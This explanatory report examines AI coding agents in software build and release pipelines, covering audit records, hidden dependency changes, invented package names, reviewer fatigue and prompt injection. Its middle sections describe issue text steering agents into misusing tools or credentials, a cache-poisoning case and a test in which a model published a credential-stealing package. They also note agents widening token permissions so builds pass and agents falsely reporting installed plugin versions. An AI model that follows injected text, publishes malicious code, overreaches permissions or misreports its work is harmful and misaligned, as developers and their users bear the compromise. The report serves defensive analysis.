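# AI agents in software build and deployment pipelines: hidden complexity, audit logs and the tracing of decisions

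## What do AI agents do in a software pipeline, and what records does it keep?

A software pipeline is the sequence of automated steps that builds, tests, packages and releases a change to a program's code. Developers also call it CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. For most of the history of software pipelines, people wrote the changes and fixed scripts handled the steps from building to release. AI agents now do part of both jobs. An agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. In software work, those actions include writing code, choosing the outside libraries it relies on, editing build instructions and starting releases.

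Often a single person approves an agent's code changes. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) covers 25,264 pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) that agents produced in 2,361 open-source projects. In the most common pattern, one developer both reviewed and modified the agent's work. The reviewer normally reads the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files. A change can also bring in dependencies, permissions and downstream effects that the diff doesn't show, and these make up its hidden complexity. If one of them causes a problem later, investigators have to rely on the pipeline's records, most of which are types that predate agents.

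### One change, from task to release

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a paper from the software company JFrog, uses a small invented example. An ordering system needs a limit on how fast clients can submit orders, and the task is filed in an issue tracker as FIN-3678. A script can file such a ticket and notify someone, but an agent can read it and decide which files matter, which guidelines apply and which technique to use. In the example, the agent chooses a token bucket, an allowance of requests that refills at a steady rate.

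The next stage is editing, where scripts do little more than check formatting and style, while the agent writes the code and may add a dependency, meaning outside software that the program or its build needs. The finished edit becomes a commit, a saved change with a name, a date and a message. A pull request submits the commit for review, and a script can block it from merging into the main code until a review or a required check has passed. An agent may write the pull request's description, comment on the code as a reviewer, or revise the code in response to someone else's comments.

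Next, a script runs the tests. It uses the same commands every time and reports which checks passed, but failures need interpretation because some tests occasionally fail when nothing is wrong. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes having an agent interpret them. The agent could run the test again, quarantine it so that it no longer blocks the change, or let the change fail. At the security check, the agent could block the change, allow it or open a pull request with a fix, but a fixed rule would always block changes with critical vulnerabilities.

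During the build, a script fetches the dependencies and turns the source code into an executable program. Another script packages the program under a version number and uploads it to a registry, where other people and machines can download it. An agent has little to decide while these scripts run. It influences the result earlier, by editing the files the scripts read, or afterwards, by investigating a failed build and proposing a repair.

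Release is the last step. A script copies the package to the servers, often for a small share of users first, in what is called a canary release. In the design by Baqar and colleagues, an agent watches error rates and response times during the canary and decides whether to extend the release, pause it or roll it back. A separate program checks each decision against written rules. It allows a rollback if the agent reports a confidence above 0.8 and the release is still a canary; otherwise it requests human approval or refuses. The paper describes four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only recommends to one that acts alone under continuous audit and a kill switch. To reach the top level, an agent needs a 95% success rate over 100 deployments with no rule broken. The paper's results are partly simulated, so they are better evidence of what an agent could decide than of usual practice.

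Actual use looks more cautious. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, recommends fixed scripts for builds, tests and deployments, and agents for work that needs interpretation, such as sorting bug reports or proposing improvements. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,265 pipeline files that call an agent. By its rough classification, 38% of these files have the agent review changes, 34% have it triage incoming reports, and only about 6% have it implement changes.

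### The parts of an agent

An agent is made up of several components that act together. The model produces text, including requests to use a tool. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the context, tools and permissions, and carries out the actions. A run is a loop that begins when the harness sends the model the task, some instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, for instance to write a file. The harness checks the request against the permissions, carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to make its next request. The loop ends when the model stops making requests or the harness stops it.

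Tools let an agent read and write files, run commands, or reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Kainan and Hershman point out that the company that trains a model does not choose the tools, credentials or release checks in somebody else's pipeline. A model that is harmless in one harness may therefore be able to publish software in another.

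Part of an agent's context comes from the project itself. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found instruction files for agents in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects. The median set of instructions is 818 words long. Nearly three quarters of the sets include rules about building, the working environment or delivery, so a reviewer who wants to know what steered an agent has to read these files as well as the prompt.

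An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them parts of the task. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the log of a code review in which the main agent sent the same change to three sub-agents for review. One returned nothing, and the main agent continued without it, selecting its findings based on the agreement between the other two.

### Who or what starts the run

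Usually a developer types a request or assigns a ticket to the agent, then reviews the result. A project can also set agents to run on a schedule or whenever something happens in its repository, the shared store of its code and history. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature in public preview, works this way. Each workflow is a text file. The top part sets when the agent runs, what it may read and which changes it may make, and the bottom part gives it instructions in plain language. In an example from GitHub's documentation, the agent runs daily with read access, summarises the last 24 hours of activity and may only create a new issue containing the summary.

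A compiler turns the file into an ordinary script for GitHub Actions, the platform's pipeline service. Edits to the top part require recompiling, while edits to the instructions take effect at the next run. By default, the agent has only read access. A separate job makes the changes the file allows, after removing secrets from them. A project can require a named person to approve before that job starts. A workflow's author can also give the agent direct write access, which bypasses most of these safeguards.

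*Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of these workflows run by the developers of .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. Every 12 hours, one agent investigates failed pipeline runs and files issues about them. A second agent reads those issues, then attempts repairs and opens draft pull requests, or asks the code's owners for help. Once a day, a third agent reviews both agents' performance and the maintainers' comments, and proposes edits to their instructions. After maintainers rejected an attempted change to a cryptography test, the third agent proposed a rule that such cases should go to the specialists, which a person reviewed and merged. The runs all start automatically, and the agents communicate only through issues, pull requests and run records.

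*GH-AWTrace* collected 562,877 workflow logs, of which 45% came from scheduled runs and 8% from runs started by the trigger meant for manual starts. The difference matters for any later inquiry, because a developer who starts a run wants that particular piece of work, while a scheduled run may have no one behind it except whoever wrote the workflow file, perhaps months earlier.

### How much of the work agents do

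Published figures on AI in software work measure either how much code AI generates or how many actions an agent takes without approval, and readers easily confuse the two.

Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of all new code at the company in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. Claude now writes about 90% of its own code, according to a stock-market filing by its developer, Anthropic, cited in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Writing code is a narrower task than directing the work, however. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26%.

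Estimates for public projects depend heavily on the sample. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, 2026) found traces of coding agents in 72% of projects created after August 2025, against 26% of older ones. Amplifying (2026), which runs an index of coding agents, sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests and found a visible agent mark on 17.8% of them as of December 1. Both counts miss agents that leave no mark, and some projects forbid crediting an AI. Among instruction files with rules on commit messages, Zarzycki found that 7.4% forbid it and 3.5% require it. Agents that run inside the pipeline are much rarer than agents that write code for it. Ogenrwot and colleagues found agents running in the pipelines of 7.9% of active repositories less than a year old and 2.6% of older ones.

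The best numbers on unapproved actions come from one product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It used to ask the user before running most commands. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have started in an "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off, and that users who get permission prompts approve 97% of them.

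Neither kind of figure can be predicted from the other. The engineers at Google approve a finished change, while the prompts in Claude Code concern individual steps towards one. A company can have AI write nearly all its code and still review every change before release. But by then the agent may already have installed a package, deleted a file or contacted an outside service, and reviewing the diff comes too late to prevent that.

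### The records a pipeline keeps

| Record | Question it should answer | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | What changed in the code, when, and under whose name? | Commits, with author, date and message |
| Build log | Did the build and the tests work, and if not, where did they fail? | Commands and their output |
| Platform audit log | Which account did what on the platform, and when? | Merges, changes to settings and permissions |
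| Session log | What happened during one agent run? | Prompts, tool calls, results and replies |
| Bill of materials | Which components does the product contain? | Names and versions of packages |
| Build provenance | What source code and what build process produced this package? | Source commit, build system, inputs; often a signed statement, called an attestation |

Suppose that, months after the release, somebody finds a security hole in a library that the order limiter uses. The bill of materials identifies the products that contain the library. Build provenance traces the released package to a commit, and version history shows which commit added the library and under whose name. The audit log shows which account merged it. These records all work as intended, but they don't show which agent session chose the library, which model and tools that session used, or what the agent had read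 beforehand. Kainan and Hershman make this criticism to support their own record format, and JFrog sells products in this area, but the gap is clear from what the older records contain.

Of the records in the table, only the session log is designed around agents. In the format that Kainan and Hershman propose, it records the harness and its version, the model requested and the model used. It then lists every event in order with its time: the prompt, the model's written reasoning, each tool call with its arguments, each result and the reply. In their invented example of an order limiter, it takes three sessions and about twenty minutes to produce one commit. One employee, Ada, is listed as both the accountable owner and the reviewer.

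This detail may not last. When an agent runs inside GitHub Actions, its output goes into the execution log. According to Khelifi and colleagues, GitHub deletes the execution logs of public projects after at most 90 days and the bare record of a run after 400 days. Version history lasts as long as the repository, but it contains the least information about the agent.

Version history was designed with human authors in mind, so it could leave out much of the reasoning behind a change. A five-word commit message was enough when a colleague could ask the author what they had meant, what else they had tried and why they had picked one library over another. Code review also assumes that the reviewer can question someone who knows more about the change than the diff contains, and who will probably still be around if it breaks. Once an agent's session ends, there is no author to ask. A developer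 can show the diff to the same model and request an explanation, but the new run has no memory of the old one unless the harness supplies it, and a repeated request may take a different path. Human authors also forget and change jobs, and volunteers on open-source projects disappear without notice, so the old arrangement was always less reliable than it looked. The developer who approved the agent's change can still be asked about it, but they can describe only what they saw.

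### Four questions about a decision

Decision traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back to the actions, inputs, authority and reasons that produced it. For the vulnerable library it comes down to four questions:

- What happened? Which run added the library, and what else did that run do?
- On whose authority? Did anyone ask for a new library or permit one, and did they have the right to?
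- Why? What led the agent to this library instead of another, or none?
- Is the record complete and unaltered? Could someone have edited it, or could events be missing from it?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A full list of commands may not show whether anyone allowed them, and a valid permission does not explain why the agent made a choice. A digital signature helps with part of the last question because it exposes later edits, but Kainan and Hershman note that it cannot show that the signed record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true.

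Baqar and colleagues propose a decision log for their release agent, with separate fields for the action, the policy check's result, any human override and a summary of the rationale. For a single rollback, those fields help answer the first three questions. But the model writes the rationale, which may not state what caused the choice, and no field in the log can show that the system failed to write an entry.

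## How do agents add dependencies and workflow changes that are hard to see?

Some lines in a diff are instructions to other software, such as a line that makes a package manager download code from the internet or one that makes a pipeline service grant a permission. The diff shows these instructions but not their effects.

Take an invented example. A company's billing service fails to build overnight, and a developer asks an agent to repair it. The build log contains two errors. A library that produces invoices no longer works with the current version of the programming platform, and a step that saves the test report to the repository lacks permission to do so. The agent changes one line in each of two files:

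```diff
-  "invoice-library": "^2.4.0"
+  "invoice-library": "^3.0.0"

-  contents: read
+  contents: write
```

The first edit updates the library to a newer version that relies on different packages, so the package manager adds some packages and updates others, 14 in all. One of them has a script that runs during installation. The second edit lets the workflow's token, a temporary credential that the pipeline service issues for each run, change code in the repository, which it could previously only read. The build passes, and the agent correctly reports that it has fixed both errors.

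### From one line to fourteen packages

Most programs rely on packages that other people publish in a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A file called a manifest lists the packages a project uses directly. Each of those packages has its own manifest, and the package manager follows the lists until it has found everything the program needs. Google engineers Anugerah and Martin-Jones calculated in *The Surprise of Multiple Dependency Graphs* (2025) that the average npm project has more than 85 direct and indirect dependencies.

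A manifest usually gives a range of acceptable versions. In npm, `^2.4.0` allows any version from 2.4.0 up to but not including 3.0.0. Some package managers pick the lowest version that fits, but npm and Python's pip pick the newest, so the same manifest can produce a different set of packages next week. On an average day, this changes the dependencies of 6.22% of npm packages and 4.63% of PyPI packages. The operating system and the project's other packages also affect the result. Anugerah and Martin-Jones counted about 6.2 × 10<sup>42</sup> combinations that the version rules allow for webpack, a popular build tool whose manifest names 23 packages.

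When two packages need incompatible versions of a third, many package managers stop with an error, but npm gives each package its own copy, as *why npm dependency trees are so big* (2026) explains. An agent that judges its work by whether commands succeed gets no sign that the project now contains two versions of the same code.

A project can fix the outcome in a lock file, which records the exact version of every package. If the billing service has one, the diff shows the 14 changes as machine-written entries with names, versions and checksums, but not the code inside the packages. The recorded versions can also change whenever a developer or an agent regenerates the file. The lock file doesn't apply to outsiders who install the project as a library, because their package managers choose the versions again. For the same reason, Anugerah and Martin-Jones argue that a bill of materials suits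 a finished application but misleads the users of a library.

Installation scripts are a different problem because they run before the tests start, with the permissions of the account that is installing the package. They usually do something harmless, such as compiling a component for the machine, and some package managers block them unless the project allows them. In the billing example, the account belongs to a pipeline job. If that job can reach the token, a script from one of the 14 packages can now change the company's code. Each of the agent's two edits has a reasonable explanation, but a reviewer can't tell from either line in the diff that together they make this possible.

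The security company Bloom found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting indirect dependencies, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026). Bloom sells protection against malicious packages, so it has a commercial interest in high figures. The figures also can't show an increase without a matching count of the packages people install by hand.

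### Packages that do not exist

A language model can write the name of a package that nobody has published. Trying to install that package normally fails, but anyone can register an unused name. If an attacker has already registered it, the install command installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement. Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked the package names in the 199,840 answers against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were of packages that did not exist when the model wrote the answer. Spracklen and colleagues, whose questions Churilov reused, had tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found averages of 5.2% for commercial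 models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The one open-weight model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, performed about as well as the commercial models. The lowest rate in the older study was 3.59%, so the best commercial models have barely changed.

Such rates are easy to inflate. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave figures about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted correct names as invented when a package's name in code differed from its name in the registry. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on a user's own machine, flagged 179 of 823 package names as suspect, but only half were missing from PyPI. The other half existed and had suspicious descriptions, and they may be the more immediate danger because they can be installed.

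Churilov also found 104 package names that all five models invented. An attacker who registered one of them could reach the customers of several AI companies at once. Few people seem to have tried this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and one of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Most of the others contain files that Churilov did not inspect, and some may belong to researchers who reserved the names as a precaution. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

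These tests asked for code in a single reply. An agent with tools can look up a package name, or notice a failed installation and try something else, so its rate of lasting errors is probably lower. Neither check helps once an attacker has registered the name, because the lookup and the installation then both succeed.

The wrong name can also come from a source the agent has good reason to trust. Many companies publish files that help AI systems navigate technical documentation. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, relays an experiment by an Israeli start-up that examined 8,265 of these files. In 120 of them, the instructions pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published test packages that did nothing except contact their server. Within an hour, the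 server received a connection from a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The programs behind the installations included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. These installations happened without a model inventing a name or an attacker planting the instructions.

### Dependency changes in agents' pull requests

An existing package can be a bad choice too, for instance if the agent picks a version with a published vulnerability. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests from 2,807 popular GitHub projects. They checked each new version against the vulnerabilities that were public on the day of the pull request.

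| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Share with a known vulnerability | 2.46% | 1.64% |
| Vulnerable choices for which a safe version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that only a major upgrade can fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities introduced | 924 | 659 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |

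Agents introduced slightly more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed three times as many as they introduced. But Singla and colleagues warn that the two groups may have worked on different tasks. Their totals suggest that the tasks did differ, since human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes and agent pull requests fewer than two. Some of the people were probably doing routine maintenance to replace old versions.

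The row on major upgrades is harder to explain away. Needing a major upgrade, which may break existing code, suggests that the agent chose a version well behind the current release. Tencent's security laboratory (2026) also lists outdated versions as a typical weakness of coding agents. A likely cause is that a model learns version numbers from training data that stops at a certain date.

It is less clear how often agents add dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests from the same collection, AIDev, and found that only 1.3% added a new dependency. Three quarters of those specified a version. But Singla and colleagues classify 45% of the agents' changes as additions, or about 24,000. A few enormous pull requests may account for some of the gap, but the two teams must also have counted differently. *How Humans,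 Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the data end on 1 August 2025, so both studies describe the agents of that year.

### Plugins, skills and tool servers

An agent has its own dependencies. Developers extend it with plugins, skills (bundles of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task) and tool servers that connect it to other systems. These extensions can affect every line the agent writes, but they don't appear in the product's bill of materials because none of their code ends up in the product.

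Agent skills often run with all the permissions of the developer who installed them. Trent (2026) collects recent findings on their quality in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*. The security company Snyk found at least one critical problem in about 13.4% of the skills it examined. A later study of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, fewer than two in a thousand. Careless skills seem to be far more common than hostile ones, although a careless skill may still expose a password. Trent also describes malware that edits the agent's settings so that it runs whenever a session starts. Uninstalling the package that installed the malware does not remove it, because the settings are stored elsewhere.

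The usual defence against a plugin that later becomes harmful is to pin it to a reviewed version. A marketplace can review a plugin, record the identifier of the reviewed commit and have agents install only that commit. Git, the standard version-control program, calculates the identifier from the commit's content, so if anybody alters the code, the identifier changes and should no longer match the pin.

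In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in this arrangement, which it named Plugin4Shell. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the affected agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. The flaw affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, according to both AIR and Constantin (2026). Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so a developer could receive the substituted code without doing anything.

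AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and it says that customers of both were safe. Its account of the mechanism doesn't depend on that claim. According to Trent, Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes, Microsoft had not yet fixed Copilot when AIR published, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. The false report matters as much as the flaw to anyone who later investigates an incident, because a record of what the agent installed would contain the identifier of the reviewed code even though other code was running.

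### Triggers, caches and permissions

Small edits to a workflow file's triggers, caches or permissions can have large effects.

A pipeline job's trigger determines who can start it. On GitHub, the `pull_request` trigger withholds the project's secrets from a workflow run on a stranger's proposed change, while the similarly named `pull_request_target` can make them available. Ogenrwot and colleagues surveyed pipeline files that call an agent and found 327 that use `pull_request_target`. Only 55% of these restrict who can start the job.

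A cache saves time by keeping downloaded packages from one run for the next, but it can also carry files from a job with few permissions into one with many. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites a case called Clinejection, which Snyk analysed. Text in an issue (an entry in a project's public list of bugs and requests) influenced an agent, and a poisoned cache then carried the compromise into the workflow that published releases. An attacker could then publish a package without authorisation and without changing the release workflow's file.

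Permissions determine what the token can do. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that, among agent workflows that an issue or comment can start, 85% limit who may start them, but only 19% state the token's permissions. If a workflow file leaves them out, GitHub applies a default from the project's settings, so someone reading the file cannot tell what the agent can do.

Agents do not often edit pipeline files. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) found that 2,383 of about 33,600 agent pull requests (7%) changed them. Maintainers merged 67.8% of these pull requests, compared with 71.8% of the rest. Pipeline runs succeeded about equally often in both groups, at roughly 75%, which Ghaleb takes as a sign that agents handle such changes reliably. However, a successful run is weak evidence that permissions are set correctly, because a build fails when a permission is too narrow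 but not when it is too broad. An agent working towards a passing build therefore has a reason to widen permissions and none to narrow them. Neither Ghaleb nor Ogenrwot and colleagues counted how often agents widen permissions.

### Untrusted text read as instructions

Anyone with an account can open an issue on most public projects, and many projects have an agent read incoming issues. If an issue contains instructions, the agent may follow them as though they came from the project. This is called prompt injection, and Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways it reaches a pipeline.

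On the direct route, the text causes the agent to misuse its own tools. On the indirect route, the text influences the agent's reply, and an ordinary script then acts on that reply. A workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository was vulnerable to both. It placed the title and body of each new issue in a prompt, asked the model to choose labels, and passed its answer to a script that applied them. Restricting the agent's tools does not close the indirect route, because the script has the permissions needed to act on the reply.

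Wang and colleagues built a program that traces outside text through workflow files and ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519, and after checking each by hand they judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all workflows. In 86.5% of these, the outside text came from issues. The indirect route was present in 84.5% and the direct route in 20.8%; some had both. The researchers reported 85 cases privately to the projects and asked another 102 to open a private channel first. By the time of writing, maintainers had accepted or fixed 24.

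The "exploitable" rating here is based on reading the files, not on attacking live projects, and many of the workflows only add labels or post comments. Nearly four fifths of the cases also involve a single ready-made component, GitHub's `ai-inference`, so better defaults there could remove much of the problem. Defaults can also spread weaknesses. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes research on the workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran in their own repositories. In Anthropic's case, an attacker could use an issue to run commands and steal credentials. Customers who had copied similar default settings could have the same weakness without having written any of it.

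### One agent's error as another's input

Text can mislead an agent even when no attacker wrote it. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It warns that agent systems consist of many connected parts that act in sequence, so unexpected behaviour in one can spread through later steps, and that closely connected parts can fail together because of small, unnoticed incompatibilities.

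A later chapter, on structural risks, illustrates this with a scenario in which no single bug explains the outcome. Several agents split a job into planning, looking up information and carrying out actions. A small coordination flaw makes them pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results "that downstream agents accept as true". One agent picks a faulty or malicious outside tool, which feeds harmful instructions back to the others.

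The scenario is hypothetical, but pipelines already contain the connections it relies on. In the .NET project, one agent files an issue about a failed build and a second agent repairs it, so if the diagnosis is wrong, the second agent is given the wrong task. Suppose an earlier agent in the billing example had written the error report and guessed that the token needed write access. The repairing agent would then be following instructions, and its pull request would look well founded.

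Errors can last longer if they enter an agent's standing instructions. In Microsoft's azure-dev project, Khelifi and colleagues found a weekly workflow that reads reviewers' comments on merged changes and proposes new rules for the project's coding agent. In August 2026 the workflow went through 49 pull requests, and its proposals included a rule that the agent should remove credentials from web addresses before logging them. A maintainer refined the proposals and merged them. If a mistaken rule were merged, it would influence all the agent's later work without appearing in any later diff.

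Nobody has measured well how often such errors spread. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 that tested attacks and released their materials. Most of those tests involved a single agent.

### Do human developers create the same risks?

Most of what makes dependencies hard to see predates coding agents, including version ranges, indirect packages and installation scripts. Attackers were registering misspelt package names more than a decade before models began to invent package names. People are also slow to replace vulnerable code. Anugerah and Martin-Jones report that in 2024, three years after a severe flaw was discovered in the Java library Log4j, 13% of its downloads were still vulnerable versions. A tired developer facing the broken billing service might well have made the same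 two edits.

Agents mainly increase the speed and volume of dependency and workflow changes. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) classifies attacks through dependencies as an old risk that agents make more dangerous, partly because an agent can write harmful code and run it almost immediately. The AIDev collection held about 456,000 agent pull requests when its data ended in August 2025, and *VeeReview* (2026) now puts it at 932,791. Even if agents made mistakes no more often than people, that volume would produce many more mistakes.

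Human typing errors are predictable, so attackers can benefit from registering misspelt package names. The names that models invent are also predictable, and models from competing companies can invent the same one. But a developer who mistypes a name usually knows which package they meant, while a model can invent a plausible package that never existed.

Prompt injection is more likely to be new. Attackers could already insert commands into pipeline scripts, but only as valid code in the right place. With an agent, an ordinary sentence may be enough. People fall for deceptive messages too, but a project would be unlikely to give a person its credentials and tell them to act within minutes on every message from a stranger.

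An agent can create the malicious package itself. Trent recounts a case from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a Python package nobody had published. The model wrote the package, added code to steal credentials, opened a PyPI account and published it. It believed it was in a simulation, but its internet connection was real. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. Because this was a test of hacking skills and not ordinary development, it is weak evidence of how often a coding agent would do the same.

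Agents can also make some of these changes easier to see. In one run that Khelifi and colleagues logged, an agent working for Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation project, compared the code of two versions of a package before it posted a verdict on the update. Few developers do that for every indirect dependency. The same check on the billing service could have found the installation script, but the agent would also have had to look at the token's new permissions, in a different file, to recognise the danger.

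## Why do human reviewers miss these changes?

Reviewers miss hidden effects for three main reasons. The information may be missing from the diff, it may be buried among other changes, or the reviewer may see it and accept it because the tests pass and the agent's summary sounds right. All three happened in the repair of the billing service: the installation script was inside a package, the names of the 14 packages were in a long lock file, and the token's new permission was in plain view next to a passing build.

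Closer reading would help reviewers with the lock file and the permission, but they can find the script only by opening the package or using a tool that does.

### How developers supervise agents

Most of the detailed evidence on supervision is self-reported. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent run, probably because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly.

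Reviewing took more effort, partly because the developers hadn't written the code. An agent asked to fix one thing might also change others, so each new version needed another full review. To save time, some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the output for anything odd.

When the reviewers didn't know enough to judge the code, they trusted the agent. One said of unfamiliar libraries, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". This is a particular problem for dependencies, because the agent may choose a library that the reviewer has never used.

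*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, suggests that these habits are common. Only 25% of respondents said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and nearly all had accepted code that turned out to have a subtle bug. People who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported more such bugs (correlation 0.66), though the survey can't show whether one caused the other. People also miss subtle bugs in code written by colleagues.

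### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build and deploy agents makes this bias worse. Users have to pursue their own goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and results faster than they can read them. If the agent seldom needs help, they lose track of what it is doing and get less practice at the work themselves. They are then least prepared to step in when it matters most, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The paper's argument is based on earlier research, and some of the evidence for lost skills comes from other activities, such as essay writing.

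Approval fatigue is a narrower problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. According to the software blog Hyrax, people in an Anthropic test blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. The test measured actual behaviour, but Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used the comparison to justify making the classifier the default. People approve 97% of prompts in ordinary use, but this is weaker evidence of fatigue because most of those commands are probably harmless.

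Reviewers of finished changes may also get used to approving. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people in the AIDev collection, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

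Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure code quality. If the agents improved during those seven months, approving more of their work would have been reasonable. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that may be waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found that approvals rose with experience but did not find the expected shift towards lower-effort wording in the comments.

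### More changes for each reviewer

The best evidence on workload comes from a single software company, whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were also larger, with a median of 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for the rest.

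| Share of pull requests with | Earlier in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But developers usually reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so an overly broad permission, or a vulnerable package that no one has exploited yet, would not show up in these figures.

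*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. The developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling a revision as the work of an AI or a person made no clear difference, so telling reviewers that an agent wrote the code may not make them more careful.

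### The chance of catching everything

A reviewer who catches most problems can still miss something in most changes. If a change has five hidden effects and the reviewer catches each with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of catching all five is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. The reviewer finds four of the five on average, but misses at least one in about two out of three such changes.

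A second reviewer of equal skill helps a great deal if the two make unrelated mistakes. Both then miss a given effect with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the chance that together they catch all five rises to 0.96<sup>5</sup>, or about 82%. If the second reviewer has exactly the same blind spots as the first, that chance stays at 33%.

Blind spots can also make a single reviewer catch or miss all five effects together. If all five are in the lock file, and the reviewer reads the whole file 80% of the time and skips it otherwise, the chance of catching everything is 80%. But the chance of missing everything is 20%, up from about 3 in 10,000 if the effects were missed independently. If the diff leaves out any of the effects, no number of reviewers can catch all five by reading it.

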